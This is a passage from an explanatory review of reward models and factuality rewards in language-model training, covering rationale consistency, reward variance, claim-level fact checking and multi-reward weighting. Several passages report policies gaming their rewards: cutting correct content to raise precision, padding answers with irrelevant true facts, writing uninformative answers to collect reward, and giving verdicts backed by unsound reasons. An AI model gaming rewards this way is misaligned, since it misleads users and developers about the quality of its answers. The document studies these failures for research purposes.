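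Wang, Liu and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency. They split the human explanations into separate points, had each model list five reasons for its choice, and used another language model to match reasons to points one to one. The score is the share of human points that a model's reasons matched. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. Although o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower.

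Rewarding only the verdict made the reasons given for it worse. When the team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking evidence takes effort and seldom changes the verdict, so this reward did little to preserve it.

The proposed remedy multiplies two rewards:

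reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (match between the model's reasons and the human ones)

The match score is higher when the reasons that people gave appear early in the model's list. Suppose people gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons match two of them. The fraction of the model's reasons that match is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third. Adding these fractions and dividing by the four reasons people gave produces a score of (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the model's fourth and fifth reasons are the matches instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16. The model gets no reward for a wrong verdict, whatever reasons it gives. The team also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

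With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements about knowledge and reasoning, reached 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for training on verdicts alone. On creative writing, which the training data did not target, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. The team then trained a policy with each reward model. On a creative writing benchmark, the policy trained with the combined reward scored 69%, and the other scored 62%. On hard prompts, the gain from 19% to 21% was within the margin of error.

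Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, tried a similar remedy, giving a reward only when both the verdict and the reasons were right. They measured "spurious correctness", the share of correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive point. On one test, training a 14-billion-parameter model on verdicts alone raised this share from 40% to 47%, while their method lowered it to 29%. Training on verdicts alone does not always cause this damage, since it changed the share little in a smaller model.

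Wang, Liu and colleagues call the fault "deceptive alignment", a term usually reserved for a model that hides its aims during training. Their evidence does not show that the model is hiding anything. The model may simply have learned a shortcut. The reasons a model writes also may not be what produced its verdict, so training could improve the explanation more than the judgement, although the gains in accuracy suggest that it improved both.

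The method rewards agreement with the reasons people gave, which is a bigger limitation for factual correctness. If raters overlook a false date, as crowdworkers often do, a reward model that catches it gets no credit. R-Align relied less on human reasoning, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward model's reasons matched them.

### How often reward models are right

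Held-out accuracy is the share of comparisons not used in training in which a reward model picks the answer labeled as better. The figures below come from Lai and colleagues, who used general language models from 2025 as reward models. The first two tests use human preferences. The labels in the third, RewardBench 2, are mostly based on whether an answer is correct or follows the instructions. Random guessing would score 50% on each test.

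| Model | HelpSteer3 | PPE human preferences | RewardBench 2, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 68.7% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 69.8% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 64.7% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, without reasoning | 72.8% | 60.4% | 85.3% |

A model small enough to run on a laptop comes within about ten points of the best models on every test, probably in part because human choices are noisy. If each labeller picks the better answer 83% of the time, as the agreement rates in OpenAI's summarisation work suggest, a flawless reward model would match a single labeller only 83% of the time. Models with quite different abilities can therefore get similar scores, in the sixties and seventies, on human preferences.

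*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a section that tests for factual errors. It has 475 questions that people had asked chatbots, each with four answers, one of which is accurate. Some of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and others came from models instructed to make subtle errors. A reward model has to score the accurate answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

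The best score in the paper was 87.2%, from LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model. Skywork-Reward-V2, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 84.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 82.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.5%. A small model trained for the task can thus beat a much larger general one. On the mathematics questions, however, Gemini scored 89.8% and Skywork 77.6%. In the paper's own experiments, training on one collection of preferences worked better for factual accuracy, and training on another worked better for safety and staying on topic.

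These scores depend on imperfect labels. Malik and colleagues labelled an answer accurate or inaccurate only when two language models agreed, and checked a sample by hand. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious items from the factuality part and found that about half had the wrong label. In one, a user asks for a description of a frozen Venusian planet. The answer labelled correct includes the objection that Venus is hot, while one labelled wrong describes the imaginary planet as requested. Ten bad items would be about 2% of the 475, but the total is unknown because the audit covered only suspicious items. The best model failed on about 60 items, far more than the known bad labels can explain.

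A reward model can also score higher on a benchmark because it shares tendencies with the source of the benchmark's labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best reward model with a rival whose training data appear to have included judgements by GPT-4. The rival led by at most 2.2 points on parts of the original RewardBench with human labels, but by 11 to 19 points on parts where GPT-4 had supplied the labels.

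### Why accuracy does not settle how well training works

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They trained separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, stopping at different points to get a range of accuracies, from 64% to 77% for factuality. They then used these reward models to train small T5 language models to write long answers to questions. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting.

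The experiment is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The resulting answers were judged by other reward models rather than people, and the one for factuality was 77.8% accurate, barely better than the best reward model under test. Picking the top result from many runs also makes the paradox more likely to appear. Many reward models are moderately accurate and only one is the most accurate, so chance alone would usually make a moderately accurate one the winner.

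In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a firmer explanation for such results. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks answers, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores the answers that the policy actually gives. They measure this spread as reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy for the same prompt.

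Suppose a policy gives the right date half the time and a wrong one half the time. One reward model always scores the right date higher, but only by 0.51 to 0.49. Another scores its preferred date 1 and the other 0, but prefers the wrong date on a fifth of the prompts. The policy's initial rate of improvement is proportional to the average score of the right date minus that of the wrong one. This gap is 0.02 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, so the policy starts improving thirty times faster with the second model, even though it is less accurate.

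Without a KL penalty, the accurate reward model would eventually produce the better policy, since the policy would approach the right date on every prompt. With the penalty's weight β set at 0.1, the best policy under the accurate reward model gives the right date only 55% of the time, compared with about 80% under the inaccurate one. Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. That is harder with a real reward model, which may use most of its range to separate gibberish from prose and very little to separate a right date from a wrong one. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing their variance.

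"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, where the variance is that of the reward model's scores across the language model's answers. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit on the time rises tenfold. The paper also proves, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest.

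To test the theory, the team used an existing reward model as the true reward, so they could measure accuracy exactly. They trained five reward models on its preferences and made a sixth by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. It improved a 2.8-billion-parameter policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, which deliberately included an accurate reward model that improved the policy slowly.

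Accuracy mattered more when training continued. The true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models, and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's score the most but did not raise the true reward the most, because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

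Malik and colleagues found the same limit in their own benchmark. Its scores predict well how a reward model performs when it only has to pick the best of 16 finished answers. The correlation was 0.87 across 113 reward models, and the factuality part was the best predictor. The link was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 led to similar results, and some of the highest-scoring ones hardly helped because they had been built from a different version of the model than the policy.

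Reward models with similar accuracy can produce very different policies. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but with RRM-32B its average score collapsed. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Unsound reasons may have caused the collapse, but two reward models are too few to establish this, and Qwen3-14B may have had an advantage because it belongs to the same family as the policy.

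A reward model's size may also matter. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. The larger model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition. However, reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably bring better results.

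Some of a reward model's errors may be harmless or even helpful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a wrong score has a negligible effect if the policy almost never gives the answer being scored. Scoring a common but mediocre answer too low can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer when it could learn a better one. A measure that weighs errors by the harm they do usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

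No level of accuracy therefore makes a reward model good enough for every policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use the training recipe behind a benchmark's top reward model to train their own version from the model they want to improve, rather than simply downloading the top one.

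## Factual correctness as a reward

A reward model fitted to human ratings learns to penalise the factual errors that raters notice, but crowdworkers miss many errors. Developers can rely less on raters by having software check each answer against documents and using the result as the reward. They first have to decide what the software should check for, because "factually correct" can mean at least three things.

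### Supported, true, or known to the model

A claim is supported if a given source text backs it, and true if it describes the world correctly. It is consistent with the model's knowledge if it matches the answer the model reliably gives to the same question on its own.

These can differ when a source is out of date. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. Suppose a user pastes a 2021 travel guide into a chat and asks for the name of the capital. The table assumes that each model has learned the contents of its training text.

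| Answer | Supported by the guide | True today | Consistent with a model trained on text up to 2021 | Consistent with a model trained on text up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nur-Sultan | yes | no | yes | no |
| Astana | no | yes | no | yes |

A reward for support would teach the model to repeat the outdated name. A reward for truth would penalise the outdated name, but only if the checker had a more recent source. A reward for consistency would reinforce the older model's mistake, but it would also discourage lucky guesses, such as a correct date for a battle. A reward for truth would encourage those guesses.

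The best target depends on the task. Someone who wants a summary of the guide needs to know what it contains, while someone booking a flight needs the current name.

In *RAG-Reward*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose to judge answers by whether the retrieved text supports them. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Their criteria require a model to follow the retrieved text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. If the text gives Kazakhstan's capital as "Nur-Sultan", a model that answers "Astana" is counted as hallucinating.

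OpenAI's o3-mini compared pairs of answers on four qualities: unsupported content, completeness, conciseness and, for one type of task, references to the sources. The first two received more weight. This produced 35,000 training pairs, and people agreed with o3-mini on 81% of a sample of 300. A reward model trained on the pairs matched o3-mini's choice 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the best existing reward model the team tried. The team then used the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned a policy on the chosen answers. People preferred the new policy's answers to the old one's in 66% of 150 comparisons. These preferences combine all four qualities, so they don't show how much the new policy reduced unsupported content.

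### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most automatic checks follow a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed to measure how accurately models write biographies. They check single claims because whole sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. The procedure has four steps:

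1. **Split the answer into claims.** A language model turns "She was born in Warsaw in 1867" into "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in 1867", so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. **Retrieve evidence.** A search tool finds passages that may bear on the claim, either in Wikipedia or on the web.
3. **Judge each claim.** A second model reads the claim and the passages and decides whether the passages support it.
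4. **Turn the judgements into a number.** FActScore uses precision, which is the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

People can also do this work. Wu and colleagues trained reward models on errors that people had marked in individual sentences. But checking is slow, and Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography checked. Their annotators found support in Wikipedia for 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's, and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. An automatic version reproduced such scores with an error of less than 2%. That error is for a model's average over many biographies, where mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. Those mistakes matter more during training, because the policy learns from the scores of individual answers.

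Rewarding precision can also favor short answers over more informative ones. Suppose a model writes ten claims about Marie Curie. The evidence supports eight, contradicts a ninth (that she won her first Nobel Prize in 1905, when it was 1903) and does not mention the tenth (that she kept a cat in her laboratory). The precision is 8/10, or 0.80. If the model instead writes only that Curie was a scientist and was born in Warsaw, both claims are supported and the precision is 1.00. If GRPO samples these two answers for the same prompt, it makes the two-claim answer more likely and the ten-claim answer less likely, although the longer one contains four times as many supported claims.

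Min and colleagues warn that their score measures precision but not recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. They also found that claims later in a biography were less often supported, so a policy could usually raise its precision just by stopping early. Because every claim has the same weight, a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as a wrong cause of death.

### The first training experiments

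Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, turned these scores into training data. They sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people, and six answers to each of six questions about each of 150 medical conditions. For each person or question, they compared every pair of responses and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred.

They trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the starting model, and the other answer less likely.

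The team tried two ways of scoring claims. The first was FActScore with Wikipedia as the source. The second needed no source and aimed to measure the information stored in the model. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that fell in the largest group of equivalent answers.

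That score measures how consistently the model answers a question, which is slightly different from whether its answers agree with the claim. One of the paper's sample biographies calls the cellist Yo-Yo Ma a flautist. If the model answered "cello" 18 times out of 20, this false claim would score 0.9. The method can still work if most errors concern questions the model answers inconsistently.

The tuned 7-billion-parameter models had a 58% lower rate of factual errors in biographies and a 40% lower rate in medical answers than Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. On both tasks, training on FActScore pairs produced more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones than supervised fine-tuning. Training on confidence scores came close but did not achieve all of these improvements. Training for precision therefore does not have to remove correct information, although these answers were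 short paragraphs and left less room for cutting. The team also used FActScore to evaluate the results, so a model that had learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes would have looked better than it was.

*FLAME* (2024) built pairs the same way from 4,950 biographies, ten for each person. Each set of ten gives 45 pairs, or about 22,000 in total before any ties are removed.

### Rewarding detail and relevance as well

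In these experiments, the answers came from an earlier version of the model, so training never checked the new errors a policy made as it changed. Reinforcement learning scores the current policy's answers, but it needs a fast checker. VeriScore, a later tool that uses Google Search and extracts only claims that can be verified, took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running many steps in parallel. Their reward is:

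reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term is roughly precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality, as judged by a language model. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1 instead.

The table applies the first two terms to the Curie example, with λ set at 0.1 in the last column.

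| Answer | Plain precision | F/(T + 1) | F/(T + 1) + 0.1 · log(1 + F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, eight supported | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Two safe claims | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Three safe claims | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Only the eight supported claims | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.11 |

The team added 1 to the total to avoid dividing by zero, but this also penalises very short answers. As a result, the two-claim answer scores below the original, though the answer with three safe claims still scores above it. With the detail term, the original scores higher than both. Removing only the two unsupported claims gives the highest score in the last two columns, which is what a developer would want.

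The reward needs a separate term for relevance because a policy can add safe facts about something else. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 7,000 synthetic prompts and tested it on six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more helpful than the starting model's.

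| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
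| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not shorten answers here. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, perhaps partly because the extra 1 in the formula discourages very short answers. However, helpfulness fell, and adding the detail term lowered it further because the policy filled its answers with true but less relevant statements. Adding the relevance term fixed this problem and lowered precision by less than two points.

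The team's main model uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to 0, so its 23% gain in supported claims came without an explicit reward for detail. The team did not have people check these results because it considered human verification too expensive.

### Failing the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 0 if any part of the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model checks the whole answer against these documents in one pass, without splitting it into claims.

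The ten-claim answer about Curie scores 0 because the prize date is wrong. If the policy corrects or drops the date, the answer scores 1, even with the claim about the cat, because no document contradicts that claim. The two-claim answer also scores 1, as does "I don't know". Including detail earns no extra reward, so training relies on the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model, to preserve it.

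The results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were good. The second column gives the average share of unsupported claims on two tests with long answers. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare open-ended answers. The last column gives the average score on ten tests, which include mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Training reward | Unsupported claims | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
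|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| General quality, judged by a language model | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| No contradictions (binary) | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Rewarding general quality made the answers slightly less accurate. The quality judge seems to give little weight to facts. In one example, correcting an error raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The binary reward cut unsupported claims the most and left general ability roughly unchanged. In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy had mostly removed wrong claims, but more than a third of the remaining claims were wrong.

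The comparison with VeriScore may be a little unfair because, as the paper describes it, the VeriScore run had no separate relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had also found that helpfulness fell without one. The team also stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any ability test, which helps explain why general ability held up. With a KL penalty weight of 0.001, one policy in the team's experiments collected rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this.

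*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward and removed the KL penalty. An answer earned the main reward only if the reference material supported every claim, with small deductions for bad formatting and too little information. The table below shows the results for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B model when the reward checked only its final answers. The last column is the product of the two before it.

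| Test | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 14.2 → 6.2 | 85.2% → 95.4% | 12.1 → 5.9 |
| Biographies | 19.7 → 9.6 | 19.1% → 32.7% | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Questions on many topics (LongFact) | 23.3 → 15.9 | 84.7% → 90.5% | 19.7 → 14.4 |

On the first test, the policy gained ten points of precision but lost about half of its supported claims. Its answers were already fairly accurate, so most of what it cut was correct. In biographies, where most claims were wrong, it lost much less. The missing KL penalty may explain why this policy lost more correct information than Chen, Asai and colleagues' did, but the two experiments also differ in their models, data and rule for failing an answer.

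The team tried to restore the lost detail. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the old ones did not add claims, perhaps because the judge preferred the new policy's shorter, more accurate answers. A direct reward for the number of claims added more of them but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods compared. The effect on mathematics depended on the model. On the 2024 edition of a mathematics competition, MiMo-7B improved from 49.2% to 66.6%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 62.5% to 55.0%. The team suspects that its own training data were worse than the data originally used for Qwen3.

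It is also unclear how much the all-or-nothing rule contributes. Chen, Asai and colleagues say it makes the reward harder to exploit. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that rewarding the share of supported claims instead gave marginally better claim-level accuracy.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tested both the VeriScore reward and the binary one as rivals to their own method. They measured the results with an F1 score that combines precision, P, with R, the number of supported claims divided by the number expected (capped at 1):

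F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a good answer about Curie should contain ten supported claims, the original has an F1 score of 0.80 and the two-claim version scores 0.33. F1 therefore penalises cutting claims to raise precision.

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

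Both rewards clearly helped the Llama model and hardly changed the two smaller Qwen3 models. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains that Chen, Asai and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. If a policy removes only wrong claims, its precision rises and its number of supported claims stays the same, so F1 should rise. A flat F1 means precision barely improved or the model also dropped correct claims. Luo and colleagues used different prompts and had an interest in their rivals doing badly, but their results are a reason not to assume the gains will carry over to a new setup.

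Their own method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the final answer from the reliable steps. It raised Qwen3-8B's score to 70.6.

### Crediting individual facts

All of these rewards give a whole answer one score. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead applies a separate training signal to the words that express each claim in the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. GPT-4o splits this reasoning into claims and records which words each claim came from. A checking model then compares each claim with Wikipedia passages and gives it a score r, from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for full support.

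The team also estimates how far to trust each verdict. It removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the check again. If the score barely changes, the verdict probably did not depend on the evidence. In a pilot study with three checking models, the verdicts that changed most were also the most accurate. FARCA converts the size of the change into a weight w between 0 and 1, and the words of the claim receive this signal:

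signal = (1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|

A is the signal GRPO would have given the whole answer. Suppose the final answer is right, so A is 1, but the reasoning contains a false claim with an r of −0.8. If removing the key sentence moves r to 0, w is about 0.96 and the signal for the claim is −0.73, so training discourages the claim while reinforcing the text around it. If removing the sentence leaves r unchanged, w is about 0.31 and the signal is 0.44, so training still reinforces the false claim, but less strongly.

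On four tests of factual accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 17.9 before training. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded correct final answers to factual and mathematical questions, raised this to 23.2, and FARCA raised it to 25.4, so most of the gain came from the simpler reward. GRPO on mathematics alone lowered the average to 9.7, which shows that factual training mattered. Treating every verdict as fully reliable, or spreading the signal over whole sentences, reduced FARCA's average to 24.4.

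FARCA did not appear to harm performance in mathematics. It scored 63.2% on one test, compared with 53.2% for ordinary GRPO. This gain is puzzling because FARCA uses ordinary GRPO on its mathematics problems. Other differences between the runs may have contributed, and these could also explain some of the smaller gain in factual accuracy.

Checking every claim with a neural network takes a lot of compute. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Beyond Math and Code* that even a small run of 100 updates, with 48 answers per update and five sentences per answer, needs 24,000 checks. Their alternative, CorVer, counts how often the subject and object of a sentence appear near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence's reward is −0.2 if the count is zero, −0.1 if it is 1 to 4, zero if it is 5 to 19, and 0.1 if it is higher. A separate reward for a correct final answer applies to the whole response.

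The team checked 700 sentences by hand and found that 24% were correct when the count was zero, compared with 81% when it was 20 or more. The count is therefore informative but often misleading, and it doesn't reflect how the subject and object are related. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie died in Warsaw" would get the same reward, although she died in France.

CorVer nevertheless improved all six models tested on all five sets of factual questions. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 32.4% to 37.7%. Training took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes across two Qwen3 models, compared with about 10 hours for the fastest competing method. Both kinds of reward helped on one set of trivia questions, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66.2% with both, 59.6% without the counts and 59.0% without the reward for correct final answers.

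The reasoning itself became only slightly more accurate. In that Llama model, the share of supported claims rose from 83.7% to 85.0%, and the number of claims per response rose a little. The main tests covered only factual questions, so they would not have revealed a loss of general ability.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker can reject a true claim because it did not find the right evidence. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Seven were missing from Wikipedia, which should have mentioned them if they were true. Five were matters of opinion. The annotators had marked three by mistake, typically because the supporting information was not on the person's Wikipedia page but on another one.

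A reward that requires support will therefore penalise some true claims. One that penalises only contradicted claims avoids this, but will miss many fabricated ones, such as the claim about Curie's cat. It will probably miss the most on obscure subjects, because fewer documents could contradict the answer. Models also make more errors there. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

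False alarms can also push a policy towards short answers. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects each true claim independently with 5% probability, and an answer passes only if every claim does. An answer with ten true claims passes 60% of the time, and one with two true claims passes 90% of the time. Even a policy that never made a mistake would therefore get more reward by leaving out information. Under plain precision, both answers would score 0.95 on average.

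Bad sources are harder to deal with, because the checker can work perfectly and still reward a falsehood. In one of the 30 cases, the Wikipedia article was inconsistent about whether a film producer had won one award or several. FARCA's reliability test doesn't prevent this. If the 2021 guide is the only evidence about Kazakhstan's capital, removing its key sentence would greatly change the verdict on "Nur-Sultan", so the outdated claim would get a high weight. CorVer would probably also reward the claim, since many articles mention the country and the old name together.

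Claims can also mislead when combined. Suppose an answer reports that a company recalled a dangerous heater in March and that its chief executive resigned a week later. Both claims may be true even if the executive resigned because of illness. A claim-by-claim checker would give the answer full marks. A checker that reads the whole answer could catch the problem, but only if it detected the implication that the recall led to the resignation and had a document that gave the real reason.

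Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the words that connect them. "It is quicker, because the air is colder there" is a bad explanation of why water boils sooner at high altitude. But if the checker reduces it to the claims that water boils sooner there and that the air is colder, the answer scores 1.00 because both claims are true.

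## Relevance, completeness and the weighting of several rewards

A policy can avoid false claims by saying very little or by filling its answers with true but irrelevant statements. Developers therefore also reward relevance and completeness. An answer is relevant if everything in it helps answer the question, and complete if it includes everything the question requires.

Relevance is like precision and completeness is like recall, except that both count useful statements rather than supported ones. An ideal answer is fully relevant and complete. In practice, improving one tends to worsen the other, because a model has to predict what the user needs. Suppose a model could include four statements, which the user has a 90%, 70%, 40% and 20% chance of needing. On average, the user needs 2.2 of them.

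| Statements included | Needed statements among them, on average | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The likeliest one | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| The likeliest two | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| The likeliest three | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| All four | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Each added statement raises completeness and lowers relevance. A model that guesses better can improve both, but a reward for relevance alone favours answers with few statements, and a reward for completeness alone favours answers with many.

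### Three kinds of error, three reward models

In 2023, Wu and colleagues tested separate rewards for relevance, factual correctness and completeness, a method they called Fine-Grained RLHF. Their dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, contains ambiguous factual questions, each with Wikipedia passages to answer it from. The policy was T5-large, a 2019 model with about 770 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. It was first trained on 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen crowdworkers, chosen by a qualification test, then marked errors in its answers to other questions.

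The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they usually agreed on whether a larger unit of text contained one, so the team chose a different unit for each type of error.

| Error type | Unit of text | Agreement between two workers | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
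| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

A fact counted as correct if the passages supported it. Background information counted as relevant only if a human-written reference answer had also used it. Workers did not fact-check text they had already marked as irrelevant, so any false statement in it counted only as irrelevant. Incoherence made up about 1% of the marked errors, so the relevance reward had little to do with logical flow.

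The relevance and fact models predict whether each unit contains an error, while the completeness model predicts which of two answers is more complete. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on the same workers' overall preferences between answers. This model predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous than judgements about one kind of error.

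That is plausible, but the figures are not directly comparable. The team generated the completeness comparisons automatically from the workers' corrected answers, which may have made them more regular than human preferences. The fact model's 77.8% is also less impressive than it looks. About 68% of the sentences in its training data had no factual error, so a model that always answered "no error" would be right about that often. For relevance, the same trick would have scored about 52%. (The study that found an "accuracy paradox" in reward models later reused this dataset.)

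PPO needs one reward for each token. Wu and colleagues add the three models' scores together and subtract a KL penalty:

reward at token t = Σ wₖ · Rₖ − β · log( π(t) / π₀(t) )

The sum covers every unit of text that ends at token t. Rₖ is the score for that unit, and wₖ is the weight of that type of error. For relevance and facts, the score is +1 if the model detects no error and −1 if it does. The completeness score is given only at the last token. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, which is why the example about boiling water had scores of ±0.3 and ±0.5.

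Workers compared the resulting fine-grained policy with others on 200 test questions. They marked fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts in its answers than in those of a policy trained on overall preferences. Training on overall preferences had also reduced factual errors, but it had made the answers less relevant. The workers preferred the fine-grained policy for completeness in 19.5% of comparisons and the preference-trained policy in 9.5%, and judged the rest to be ties.

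The difference in overall quality was less clear. Workers rated the fine-grained policy better on 30.5% of questions (61) and worse on 24.5% (49), a gap that chance could easily produce. The more detailed feedback took workers about six minutes per question, about as long as the other kind.

### Removing one reward at a time

Training runs that left out one reward provide the clearest evidence that each reward has a separate effect. The first two scores below are the shares of text units in which the reward models detected no error. The completeness score has no fixed scale, and the maximum length was 200.

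| Rewards used | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without facts | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

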